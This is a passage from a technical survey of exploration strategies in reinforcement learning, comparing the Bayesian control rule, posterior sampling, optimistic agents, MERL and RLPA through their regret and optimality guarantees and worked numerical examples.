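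*A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Adaptive Control in Linear Quadratic Regulators*, by Braun and Ortega, applies the rule to a standard engineering problem in which the system responds linearly to its controls. The best controller multiplies the current state by a fixed set of numbers, the feedback gains. The usual shortcut is to compute the gains as if the current best estimate of the system were exact. In a simulated hand movement with unknown dynamics, the average error in the gains was 8.26 with this shortcut and 2.09 with the control rule. On randomly generated systems, the error was 0.54 with the shortcut and 0.11 with the rule. When the costs were also unknown, the rule had an error of 0.55, against 2.5 for a policy-iteration method. These errors measure the distance from the right expert's behaviour, which the rule aims to reduce, but they don't show how much the rule lowered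 the control cost.

In *Reinforcement Learning and the Bayesian Control Rule*, Ortega, Braun and Godsill treated 300 randomly generated policies as the levers of a bandit, so the agent never has to plan within the environment. Over 100 runs of 5,000 steps, the average reward approached the optimum. The simulated environment had ten-dimensional actions and a hidden state, but the reward depended only on which policy the agent chose, plus noise, so the test was in effect an ordinary 300-lever bandit. It provides little evidence about environments in which one policy's actions affect the next policy's rewards.

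### Matching the expert or maximising reward

Ortega and Braun accept that the control rule is not Bayes-optimal, and argue that matching the right expert is a different problem from maximising expected reward. They leave open whether the rule is a principled method with its own criterion or a heuristic approximation to Bayes-optimal control.

Besides the computation that planning requires, their 2013 paper gives another reason for not simply maximising expected reward. The agent would have to choose its whole policy before it had any evidence that its model or prior was adequate. This reason is less convincing than the one about computation, because the control rule also relies on a prior and on hypotheses that the designer chose in advance, and the designer has to compute each expert's policy before the agent starts.

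Although the goals differ, most designers care about the reward, and copying an expert is only a means to it. The control rule's choices depend on how likely each expert is to be right, but not on how much reward is at stake. In the earlier example with a destructive lever, the left lever gives a reward of 0.5, and the right one either gives 1 (prior weight 0.1) or stops both levers for good. A Bayes-optimal agent never tries the right lever and collects a total reward of 5,000 over 10,000 steps. The control rule pulls the right lever with probability 0.1 at each step, so its first pull comes after about ten steps on average.

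In the favourable environment, the control rule earns nearly 10,000 units, twice as much as the Bayes-optimal agent, which is an advantage for a designer who wants good performance there however unlikely that environment seemed. But in the other environment it earns only about 5 units. Averaged over the prior, it earns about 1,000 units, compared with 5,000 for the Bayes-optimal agent. Once the machine has stopped paying, the control rule has identified the environment and copies the right expert exactly, which means pulling the left lever forever for no reward.

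## Sampling an expert and following it for longer

In the ten-in-a-row example, the control rule takes 1,023 steps on average to identify the environment because it draws a new expert at every step. Leike and colleagues analyse an agent that instead draws an environment from its current belief, follows that environment's optimal policy for one effective horizon, and then draws again. The experts are the optimal policies for the candidate environments, so the results don't cover weaker ready-made experts.

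The effective horizon is how far ahead the agent must look to cover nearly all the reward it cares about. If the reward at step $k$ has weight $\gamma_k$, the total weight from step $t$ onwards is $\Gamma_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma_k$. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the effective horizon is

$$H_t(\varepsilon) = \min\{k : \Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon\}.$$

If each step counts for 0.99 of the one before, 90% of the remaining weight falls within the next 230 steps and 99% within the next 459. The agent's tolerance shrinks towards zero over time.

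With a tolerance of 0.1, the agent in the ten-in-a-row example draws "always A" or "always B" and follows it for 230 steps. It gets its first reward at step 10 if the draw is right and at step 240 if it is wrong. The average is 125 steps, compared with over 1,000 for the control rule and 15 for a Bayes-optimal agent. If the environment requires 20 identical actions, the average rises only to 135 steps, while the control rule needs over a million steps. Most of the remaining delay comes from following the wrong expert after the observations have ruled it out. An agent that dropped such an expert at once would match the Bayes-optimal agent here, but the theorems below are for the version that follows each draw to the end.

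### Convergence to the optimum

As before, the gap $V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})$ is the highest expected discounted reward the agent could get from its current position, minus the expected discounted reward of its policy $\pi$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap tends to zero with probability 1 in every environment of the class. It is asymptotically optimal in mean if the expected gap tends to zero, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over all steps so far tends to zero with probability 1.

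Strong optimality implies both optimality in mean and weak optimality, but neither of those implies the other. An agent that is optimal in mean can keep making bad mistakes forever as long as they become less and less likely, while a weakly optimal agent can do so as long as the share of time they take up shrinks to zero.

Leike and colleagues prove that their agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment. The result holds for any discounting and requires neither of Ortega and Braun's two assumptions.

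Leike explains the idea by sorting the candidate environments into three groups. Some have optimal policies that also do well in the true environment, so drawing one of them does no harm. Others predict too much reward, and following their optimal policies earns less than predicted, which is evidence against them. The rest predict too little reward. Following their own policies may never expose the error, but drawing an environment from the first group will, because its policy earns more than they predict.

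The proof for environments with randomness takes a different route. Over time, belief settles on environments that make nearly the same predictions under the agent's own behaviour. That behaviour includes a chance of following any one of these environments' optimal policies for the whole of the next horizon, and this chance stays above some positive minimum. The environments must therefore also nearly agree on what each of these policies would earn. Suppose the agent draws $\rho$, the true environment is $\mu$, and they agree on these values to within $\delta$. Then

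$$V_\mu^* \;\le\; V_\rho^{\pi_\mu} + \delta \;\le\; V_\rho^* + \delta \;\le\; V_\mu^{\pi_\rho} + 2\delta,$$

where $\pi_\mu$ and $\pi_\rho$ are the optimal policies for the two environments. The first and last inequalities use the agreement, and the middle one holds because no policy beats the optimum in $\rho$. The policy the agent has drawn is therefore within $2\delta$ of optimal, even if $\rho$ is badly wrong about situations that these policies never reach.

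The last step works only if $\pi_\rho$ is optimal in $\rho$. In the earlier three-lever example, one expert pulled the second-best lever in its own environment, so the agent could keep losing reward forever.

The theorem also shows that sampling overcomes the dogmatic priors that can trap a Bayes-optimal agent. In the earlier construction with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent keeps about 1% of its belief on the original environments while it obeys the prescribed policy. A sampling agent draws one of these environments about once in 100 draws and then follows the policy that is optimal for it. If the threatened punishment is real, deviating from the prescribed policy in this way triggers it.

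*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the result to games. It shows that several agents of this kind in an unknown game converge to a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only its own strategy. This requires a class of environments rich enough to include the other players.

### From a small gap to low regret

A small gap doesn't guarantee low regret, because an agent in a trap has no gap. Leike and colleagues therefore also assume recoverability, which means that switching to the optimal policy at any time regains most of the value. They prove that regret against the informed optimum then grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step tends to zero. The theorem also requires that every step has positive weight, that the weights never increase, and that the effective horizon grows more slowly than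 time.

The last condition rules out the weights $1/k^2$, which Hutter's theorem for the Bayes-optimal policy allows. With these weights, the agent's horizon is proportional to its age, so it could keep exploring for a fixed share of its life.

Geometric discounting meets all three conditions on the weights, but it makes recoverability very hard to satisfy. If a robot needs ten steps to return from the wrong room, those steps take up the same share of a fixed horizon however long the robot has been running, whereas recoverability requires the loss to shrink to zero. A horizon that grows slowly avoids both problems. With the weights $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, the horizon at 1% tolerance is about 940 steps at step 10,000 and 9,200 at step 1,000,000. Any environment with finitely many states in which the agent can always find its way back is then recoverable, even if the agent can't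 observe the state directly.

The theorem gives no rate. Its proof bounds the regret over $m$ steps by roughly $t_0 + \varepsilon m + H_m(\varepsilon)$, where $t_0$ is the time after which the agent's discounted shortfall stays below $\varepsilon$. For a million steps and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is $t_0$ plus about 19,400 units, or 2% of the available reward. But $t_0$ could be longer than any realistic lifetime. Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible for classes this general.

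### Why the gap keeps reopening

The expected gap tends to zero, but the gap in a single run may not. In an example from Leike and colleagues, a safe action always pays 0.5, and a path leads away from it. The first two steps along the path pay nothing. In one environment the path is locked forever. In each of the others it unlocks at a particular step $k$ and from then on leads to a reward of 1.

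Suppose the path never unlocks. The agent can't rule out that it will unlock later, so it keeps some belief in environments where it does. Every so often it draws one of these environments and sets out. After the first step, turning back would be best, but the agent is committed to its draw and takes the second step too. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value is then at least 0.005. This happens infinitely often with probability 1, so the agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal. The expected gap still vanishes because the attempts become rarer. The harm seems minor, since each failed attempt loses only a few rewards of 0.5.

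Leike and colleagues expect that resampling at every step could give strong optimality under strong assumptions about discounting, but Leike calls this very inefficient in practice. Leike and colleagues left open whether any agent could be strongly optimal in all computable environments, because Lattimore and Hutter had ruled this out only for deterministic agents.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, answer the question with an agent called Inq, which works for any discounting with a bounded horizon. Inq usually takes the Bayes-optimal action, but it sometimes explores by following "expeditions", which are $m$-step plans chosen to yield the most information about the environment. At each step it follows a given $m$-step expedition with a probability proportional to the expected information, capped at $1/(m^2(m+1))$. Because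 the prior has finite entropy, there is a finite amount to learn, and the exploration eventually dies away. Until then, every expedition has some chance of being completed.

Inq decides afresh at every step whether to continue an expedition. Cohen and colleagues explain that if an agent were locked into long expeditions, its value would plummet infinitely often. But deciding at every step makes Inq very unlikely to choose a long expedition all the way through. For a ten-step expedition, the probability of choosing it is capped at 1/1,100 per step, so the chance of choosing it ten times in a row is below one in $10^{30}$. Inq may still take the same actions for other reasons, but we can infer little about any practical lifetime from a guarantee that rests on such rare events.

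(Cohen and colleagues describe posterior sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues proved only optimality in mean, and left the weak form open.)

### Compared with Bayes-optimal planning

Sampling can be much worse than planning when a safe option is nearly as good as the best one. Leike and colleagues consider a class of $n$ equally likely environments, each with $n+1$ levers. The first lever always gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$. One of the others gives 1, and the rest give 0. The environments differ only in which lever gives 1.

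Let $n = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. With a discount factor of 0.98, a Bayes-optimal agent pulls the first lever forever and loses 0.01 per step, or 1 unit over 100 steps. The sampling agent never pulls the first lever, because that lever is not optimal in any of the environments. It tries the others until it finds the one that gives a reward, which takes about 50 failed pulls on average, so it loses about 50 units.

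The figure of 50 is for an agent that makes a new draw after every pull. If the agent followed each draw for 100 steps, it would lose 99 of the first 100 units on average, because its first draw is wrong 99 times out of 100. Following an expert for longer helps when it takes several steps to reveal the expert's value, as in the ten-in-a-row example, but hurts when one step would have been enough.

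The sampling agent that draws after every pull overtakes the discounting Bayes-optimal agent after about 5,000 steps, because it loses nothing more once it has found the best lever, while the Bayes-optimal agent keeps losing 0.01 per step. Over 10,000 steps, the sampling agent loses 50 units and the Bayes-optimal agent loses 100. Over a million steps, the losses are 50 and 10,000.

This advantage comes from the discounting, which makes the Bayes-optimal agent short-sighted. If it planned for total reward over 10,000 steps, it would also search for the best lever, and no agent could beat it on average over the prior. Sampling is more attractive when that planning takes too much computation, or when the designer doesn't trust the prior enough to let the agent stop exploring.

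Like the control rule, sampling never takes an action that is suboptimal under every hypothesis, as *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (2025) notes. If a 102nd lever displayed the number of the best lever but paid nothing, the sampling agent would never pull it. A Bayes-optimal agent with a long enough horizon would pull it once and lose 1 unit instead of 50.

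### What prior knowledge is worth

Finite-time guarantees are possible when the environment has a known structure. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) bounds the Bayesian regret, the regret averaged over the prior, in environments where each action's results are independent draws from a fixed but unknown distribution.

Their bound depends on the entropy of the best action, $H(A^*) = -\sum_a q(a)\ln q(a)$, where $q(a)$ is the prior probability that action $a$ is best. The entropy is zero if the agent already knows the best action and $\ln N$ if $N$ actions are equally likely to be best. Uncertainty about anything else doesn't add to it, so if a million hypotheses all recommend the same action, the entropy is zero even though the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true.

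The other ingredient is the information ratio,

$$\text{information ratio} = \frac{(\text{expected regret at this step})^2}{\text{expected information gained about the best action}}.$$

*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes this as roughly the cost per bit of information. If the ratio never exceeds $\bar\Gamma$ and the agent expects to gain $I_t$ at step $t$, its expected regret at that step is at most $\sqrt{\bar\Gamma I_t}$. The gains can't add up to more than $H(A^*)$ on average, because the agent can't remove more uncertainty than it started with. For a fixed total, the sum of the square roots is largest when the gains are equal, which gives

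$$\text{Bayesian regret} \;\le\; \sqrt{\bar\Gamma\, H(A^*)\, T}.$$

Russo and Van Roy prove that the ratio is at most $N/2$ for $N$ separate levers. With 16 levers, equal prior probabilities and 10,000 steps, the bound is 471 units. If the designer is 90% sure which lever is best and considers the other fifteen equally likely, the entropy falls from 2.77 to 0.60 nats and the bound falls to 218. If the agent sees the reward every lever would have given, the ratio is at most 1/2, and with equal probabilities the bound is 118 units, the same as Hedge's. When the average rewards depend linearly on $d$ unknown numbers, the ratio is at most $d/2$ however many actions there are. With two such numbers, the bound for 16 equally likely actions is 167.

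*A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) gives a version of the same argument that doesn't depend on $T$. The squares of the agent's expected regret at each step add up to at most $\bar\Gamma H(A^*)$ on average, even over an infinite run. With 16 equally likely levers this bound is 22, so the agent's expected regret is 0.1 or more on at most about 2,200 steps on average.

All of these figures are lower than EXP3's 942 units for 16 levers, but EXP3's bound holds for every sequence of losses. The entropy bound holds only on average over the prior, so it assumes that the prior is right. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) examines what happens when the prior is wrong. It shows that with two actions, two hypotheses and a prior weight $p$ on the true hypothesis, the worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{T/p}$ for small $p$ and $\sqrt{(1-p)T}$ for $p$ close to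 1. Liu and Li prove matching lower bounds, but their upper bounds assume that no single observation can shift the odds too far.

Their hard case has one lever that pays with probability 0.5 under both hypotheses. The other pays with slightly higher probability under the true hypothesis and slightly lower probability under the false one. Only the second lever provides evidence, and an agent that believes the false hypothesis rarely pulls it. With $p = 0.01$ and 10,000 steps, the second lever's advantage is 0.035. At its initial rate, the agent would pull that lever about 100 times, too few to detect such a small difference reliably. An agent that never learned which hypothesis was true would lose about 350 units.

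A low prior weight $w$ thus adds $\ln(1/w)$ to the loss in pure prediction. It multiplies the guarantee by $1/w$ for the Bayes-optimal policy and by $1/\sqrt w$ here. Liu and Li conjecture that the $1/\sqrt w$ dependence also holds for more than two hypotheses. They find that EXP4 has the same dependence, up to logarithmic factors, if it is tuned to benefit as much from a good prior.

### Markov decision processes with episodes

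In many problems the environment returns to its starting state every $H$ steps, as when a game restarts. Each run of $H$ steps is called an episode, and it is natural to follow one sampled expert for a whole episode. In posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL), the agent draws a Markov decision process from its belief at the start of each episode and follows the optimal policy for that process until the episode ends.

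The analysis rests on a simple fact, which *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) calls the posterior sampling lemma. Given everything seen so far, the true process and the drawn one have the same probability distribution. Their optimal values are therefore equal on average, and the expected regret in an episode equals

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{drawn}}^{\pi} - V_{\text{true}}^{\pi}\big],$$

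where $\pi$ is the policy the agent actually follows. The agent loses reward only to the extent that the drawn process overestimates this policy. Following the policy produces data about exactly those estimates, so the errors shrink.

*Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) proves the sharpest version of this result. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, the Bayesian regret grows as $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, up to logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with $K$. No method can achieve a better rate for every prior. Earlier analyses came within a factor of $\sqrt H$ of this rate only by assuming special priors, such as independent beliefs about each state and action. The new result allows beliefs about different states and actions to depend on each other in any way. This covers a designer with a list of 16 complete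 environments, for whom one observation in one room may rule out half the list and so change beliefs about every other room.

The difficulty in their proof is that an error in the drawn process affects both where the agent expects to go and how much reward it expects there. They separate the two effects by comparing the drawn process and the true process with the transition frequencies the agent has observed.

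The theorem shows how regret scales but doesn't give a useful figure for short runs. With 10 states, 2 actions and 1,000 episodes of 10 steps, $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ is about 4,500, and the largest possible regret is 10,000. With a million episodes, it is only 1.4% of the largest possible regret. But the bound also contains a term proportional to $S^2AH^2$. With its logarithms, this term exceeds the largest possible regret even for a million episodes, which is 10 million, unless its unspecified constant is small.

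Without episodes, the agent needs another rule for when to draw again. *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (2022) divides the run into artificial episodes whose length depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, the agent draws at most about 100 times in 10,000 steps on average. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) extends sublinear regret bounds to unbounded continuous state spaces.

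An agent with a Bayesian regret bound can still do badly in individual environments. As with the Bayes-optimal policy, the guarantee for any one of 16 equally weighted environments is 16 times weaker than the guarantee for the average. For the 16 levers, the bound rises from 471 units to about 7,500. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) mentions several modified versions of PSRL that combine sampling with optimism to achieve tight bounds even in the worst case.

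## Ruling experts out by optimism

Posterior sampling picks a plausible environment at random, whereas an optimistic agent ignores prior weights and always picks the one that offers the most reward. The agent keeps a list of the environments that its observations haven't contradicted, works out the highest reward obtainable in each, and follows the optimal policy for the environment where that reward is greatest. If the observations contradict that environment, the agent removes it from the list and switches to the remaining environment with the highest obtainable reward.

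In the earlier choice between a lever that always gives 0.5 and one that either always gives 1 or always gives 0, an optimistic agent pulls the uncertain lever first. If it gives 1, the agent is already behaving optimally. If it gives 0, the agent has lost 0.5 units of reward and knows which environment it is in. A Bayes-optimal agent with a prior weight of 0.1 on the better environment and a discount factor of 0.8 never pulls the uncertain lever, so if that lever gives 1, the agent forgoes half the available reward forever.

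### What a failed promise rules out

The simplest version of the rule comes from Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*. They assume a finite class of deterministic environments that contains the true one, $\mu$. Suppose the agent follows the optimal policy $\pi$ for environment $\nu$, and nothing it sees ever contradicts $\nu$. Then

$$V_\mu^\pi = V_\nu^\pi = \max_{\nu'} V_{\nu'}^* \ge V_\mu^*,$$

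where $\nu'$ ranges over the environments still on the list. The first equality holds because the agent receives exactly what $\nu$ predicts, and the second because $\nu$ has the highest promise. The inequality holds because observations can't contradict the true environment, so $\mu$ is still on the list. The agent is therefore behaving optimally even if $\nu$ is wrong about places it never visits.

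The same argument limits how many steps the agent can do badly on. With a discount factor of 0.99, the effective horizon at 1% tolerance is 459 steps. If $\nu$ predicts those steps correctly, the agent is within 0.01 of the optimum, on a scale from 0 to 1. It can be further from the optimum only during the 459 steps before a contradiction. Each contradiction removes at least one environment, so a class of 16 allows at most 15 of them. The agent therefore has at most about 6,900 bad steps, however long it runs. For $N$ environments, a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, the limit is $(N-1)\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$.

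In the ten-in-a-row example, the optimistic agent does as well as the Bayes-optimal one. But like posterior sampling, it never takes an action only to gain information.

In a random environment, observations rarely contradict a candidate outright, so Sunehag and Hutter remove a candidate environment when the probability it gave to the observations falls below a fraction $z$ of the highest probability that any candidate gave. With $N$ candidates, the chance of ever removing the true environment is at most $z(N-1)$, so for 16 candidates, $z = 1/1{,}500$ keeps this risk to at most 1%. If the true environment survives, the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value eventually falls below any chosen level and stays there. The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes.

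### A bound for arbitrary environments

A bound on the time comes from Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL), accepts any $N$ environments, including random ones that depend on the whole history. It also eliminates environments whose predictions fail, but it chooses its tests by disagreement and not by promise. The designer sets a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and an acceptable probability of failure $\delta$. With values again scaled to lie between 0 and 1, MERL repeats the following steps:

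1. Take the optimal policy of each surviving environment, and compare what all the survivors predict it would earn over the next $d = \ln(8/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Find the policy and the two environments with the largest disagreement.
2. If the disagreement is at most $\varepsilon/4$, take one step of the optimal policy for the first environment on the list, and start again.
3. Otherwise, follow the policy in question for $d$ steps. Add the amount by which the reward fell short of the higher prediction to that environment's running total. Add the amount by which it exceeded the lower prediction to the other environment's total.
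4. Strike off an environment if its total over $n$ such phases reaches $\sqrt{2n\ln(n/\delta_1)}$, where $\delta_1$ is a small number that depends on $\delta$ and $N$.

(The full version keeps separate totals for disagreements of different sizes and applies the test only at certain values of $n$.)

MERL compares total rewards because it can't count how often each action leads to each result. In a Markov decision process, the agent can count the results each time it returns to a state, but in a general environment no history occurs twice.

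For the true environment, the recorded differences average to zero, so its total is unlikely to reach the threshold. The true value of the policy lies between the two extreme predictions, so in every phase at least one of them is wrong by at least half the disagreement. MERL has no way to determine which one, which makes the proof difficult, but an environment whose predictions are often wrong builds up a total roughly proportional to $n$, which eventually exceeds the threshold. When no large disagreement is left, the remaining environments nearly agree on the value of each of their optimal policies. Any of these policies is then nearly optimal, by the same chain of inequalities as for posterior sampling.

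Lattimore and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of steps at which MERL is more than $\varepsilon$ from optimal is less than

$$d\,(k+1)\,\frac{2^{16}N}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln^2\frac{2^{9}N}{\varepsilon^2\delta_1}, \qquad \delta_1 = \frac{\delta}{32\,k\,N^{3/2}},$$

where $k$, the number of size classes for disagreements, is about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)+3$. Without constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the bound is

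$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)}\,\ln^2\frac{N}{\varepsilon\delta}.$$

As a function of $N$ alone, it grows as $N\ln^2 N$.

The constants make the bound useless for predicting how long the search will take. With 16 environments, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 200 trillion steps. With the same settings, an environment whose prediction is wrong by 0.1 in every phase is ruled out after about 4,000 phases of 438 steps each. If all fifteen wrong environments were like this, the search would end within about 26 million steps, so the constants are probably very loose.

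The growth with $N$ is necessary in general. To prove the lower bound, Lattimore and colleagues use $N$ environments with the same $N$ actions. In each environment one action is slightly better than the rest, and which one it is depends on the environment. Any agent then needs on the order of $\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)}\ln\frac1\delta$ steps, so for classes in general only the logarithmic factors might be improved. Computing time is a separate problem for MERL, since finding the optimal policies can take time exponential in the horizon.

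### Why N environments can take N trials

Suppose a lock has a four-digit code and does nothing when someone enters a wrong one. The class contains 10,000 environments, one for each code, and their promises are all equal. Each failed attempt eliminates one environment and gives no information about which of the others is true. The agent needs about 5,000 attempts on average and 10,000 at worst, and no method does better. Fourteen yes-or-no answers could in principle identify the code, but each attempt tests only one code. The answer is almost certainly no, so the first attempt yields only about 0.0015 bits on average.

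In *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, Van Roy and Dong (2019) examine whether hints help with this kind of search. Their agent is given a list of numbers, called features, for each action, and is told that some weighted sum of the features approximates the reward. If 10 features are enough to approximate it to within 0.003, the agent needs at most about 280 trials, however many actions there are. But with 10,000 codes, a designer who has no information about the right one can write down about 1,200 features that approximate the reward to within 0.25 whichever code is right, so these features don't shorten the search at all.

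More informative failures also help. If the lock showed which digits were correct, an optimistic agent would open it in at most ten attempts, because each attempt would test a new value for every digit still unknown. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same effect for combination locks that the agent works through one step at a time. An agent that can see when it has gone wrong eliminates many candidates at once. To make the problem hard, the states have to be disguised so that the agent can't see its mistakes.

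*Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) turns this idea into a better bound for deterministic environments by building them out of laws, each of which predicts only part of an observation. If an observation consists of 20 lamps, each permanently on or off, there are over a million possible environments but only 40 laws, two for each lamp. Each contradiction eliminates at least one law, along with every environment that relies on it. The 20 true laws are never eliminated, so the agent meets at most 20 contradictions instead of a million. The bound does not improve in the undisguised password example, because each code is in effect a law of its own.

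### Infinite classes

An infinite class can still have a finite bound if its members are similar enough. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference between a policy's values in them, over all policies and histories. If $N$ balls of radius $\varepsilon$ cover the class, a modified MERL eliminates whole balls, and the same bound holds for a tolerance of $2\varepsilon$. If the class is compact, finitely many balls are enough for every $\varepsilon$.

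For one lever with an unknown payout probability, ten balls of radius 0.05 cover all the possibilities. Covering the possibilities for 16 such levers takes $10^{16}$ balls, although pulling each lever a few hundred times would give reasonable estimates of all the probabilities. The bound counts every ball separately, even though one observation about a lever is evidence against a large part of the class. Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness for Markov decision processes, where their bound grows exponentially with the number of states although the true dependence is at most quadratic.

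If the password can have any length, the class isn't compact. Any two passwords give environments that are far apart, because entering one of them earns full reward in one environment and none in the other. Each environment therefore needs its own ball, so no finite bound exists. The class of all computable environments has no finite bound either.

An agent can still work through an infinite list by admitting environments gradually. Sunehag and Hutter prove that, for deterministic environments, the share of steps with mistakes tends to zero if the number of environments admitted by step $t$ grows more slowly than $t$. They state the result for an agent that maximizes only the next reward. With slower admission, the agent has fewer overoptimistic environments to test but waits longer for the true one. If it has admitted about $\sqrt t$ environments by step $t$, it doesn't admit the thousandth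 on the list until about step 1,000,000.

### Testing promises or testing disagreements

MERL can waste time testing options that are clearly inferior. Sunehag and Hutter give the example of one option whose value lies between 0.7 and 0.8 and another whose value lies between 0 and 0.3. The candidates disagree more about the second option, so an agent that tests the largest disagreement will try it, even though its best case is worse than the first option's worst case. An optimistic agent chooses the first option because its best case is better.

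Sunehag and Hutter call such testing irrational, under axioms that let an agent hold several beliefs at once and act on the most favourable. That label may be too strong, since the axioms also exclude a lot of ordinary practice. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) points out that they rule out $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, which usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally a random one. But the practical objection to MERL seems right. Sunehag and Hutter combine MERL's elimination test with an optimistic choice of action and prove a bound of order $N/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, for an agent that cares only about the next reward. For longer horizons, they conjecture that MERL's bound also holds for their optimistic agent.

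Optimism can be wasteful too. An optimistic agent prefers an option whose value lies between 0.2 and 0.85 to one whose value lies between 0.7 and 0.8, so it risks losing up to 0.6 for a possible gain of at most 0.15.

### Optimism about policies: RLPA

A designer who has ready-made policies but no description of the environments can be optimistic about the policies. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Policy Advice* (Azar, Lazaric and Brunskill, 2013) does this with an algorithm called RLPA. The agent receives $m$ policies, each picking an action from the current state of an unknown Markov decision process. Its total reward over $T$ steps is compared with $T\mu^+$, where $\mu^+$ is the long-run average reward of the best policy in the set.

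The main assumption concerns only that best policy. Wherever it takes over, it must end up circulating among the same group of states and earning the same average reward, and no other policy in the set may have a higher average from any state. The best policy then loses only a limited total amount of reward, called the span $H^+$, by starting in a bad state rather than a good one. The other policies can lead the agent into bad states, but the best one can always recover with a loss of at most $H^+$.

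RLPA runs in trials of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps. At the start of a trial it readmits all $m$ policies and sets a guess $\hat H$ for the span, usually the logarithm of the trial's length. Within a trial, it repeats three steps:

1. Give each remaining policy the score
$$B(\pi) = \hat\mu(\pi) + (\hat H+1)\sqrt{\frac{48\ln(2t/\delta)}{n(\pi)}} + \hat H\,\frac{K(\pi)}{n(\pi)},$$
where $\hat\mu(\pi)$ is the policy's average reward so far, $n(\pi)$ the number of steps it has run and $K(\pi)$ the number of separate episodes.
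2. Run the policy with the highest score until its total number of steps has doubled or the trial ends.
3. If its average reward falls further than the confidence bounds allow, stop at once and discard the policy for the rest of the trial.

The square root in the score allows for chance, and the last term allows for episodes that began in a bad state. Doubling keeps the number of episodes per policy roughly logarithmic in $T$, so the agent rarely loses reward by changing policy. Discarding protects the agent from policies with a large span, which can look good for a long time before their true average reward becomes clear. As a result, only the best policy's span affects the main bound.

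The agent readmits every policy because its early guesses of the span may be too small, in which case it may have discarded the best one. With a logarithmic guess, the guarantee begins only after $e^{H^+}$ steps, which is about 150 for a span of 5, 22,000 for a span of 10 and 485 million for a span of 20. A designer who knows an upper bound on the span could use it as the guess from the start and avoid the wait.

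After this initial period, the regret is at most

$$24(\hat H_T+1)\sqrt{3Tm\ln(T/\delta)} + \sqrt T + 6\hat H_T\,m\,(H^+\log_2 e + 2\log_2 T)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\hat H_T = \ln T$. The main term grows as $\sqrt{mT}$, up to logarithmic factors, and the numbers of states and actions don't appear. By comparison, the regret bound for UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm that learns the whole process from scratch, grows as $S\sqrt{AT}$ for $S$ states and $A$ actions. If the best policy also beats every other one by a fixed margin, and all the spans are finite, RLPA's expected regret grows only as a power of $\ln T$.

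For 16 policies and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound exceeds the total available reward until nearly 300 million steps. In the running example of 10,000 steps, the confidence margins are so wide that RLPA would do little more than rotate through the policies. A policy must run for about 70,000 steps before its margin falls below 1, the whole range of the reward.

Azar and colleagues tested RLPA on square grids of various sizes, with four possible environments that differ in which two of the four directions of movement work reliably. RLPA received the optimal policy for each environment, a second method received full models of all four, and UCRL2 received neither. The results are averages over 100 runs of 100,000 steps each. RLPA's regret per step hardly changed with the size of the grid, while UCRL2's rose nearly to the maximum. The method with models did best on small grids but lost its lead as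 the grids grew, even though it had more information than RLPA. On a grid with 64 states, RLPA had the lowest regret throughout, with slight rises whenever a new trial readmitted the discarded policies.

These tests favour RLPA because there were only four policies and one of them was optimal. The regret bound doesn't explain the results, because at 100,000 steps it exceeds the largest possible regret.

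Policies can form a password problem just as environments can. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, restate a lower bound for episodes of $H$ steps. In the worst case, finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best of $m$ takes on the order of $\min(A^H, m, SA)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. If $m$ is the smallest of the three numbers, no method beats trying each policy about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times by more than logarithmic factors. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning with Low-Rank MDPs and Rich Observations* (2021) constructs a class for which an agent that knows one of the policies is optimal can still need nearly as many episodes as it would take to test every policy separately.

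The search is shorter if the policies have a lot in common. In an example from Jia and colleagues, each policy takes action 1 in a single state of its own and action 0 everywhere else. The agent can pick a stage of the episode at random and play 1 there, whatever the state. Each such episode tests whichever policy would have acted the same way, so the number of episodes needed grows as $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, however many policies there are. RLPA doesn't share data between policies like this. Azar and colleagues expect sharing to help in practice, but warn that averages of many short fragments might not converge to a policy's true long-run average.

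### When a false promise does harm

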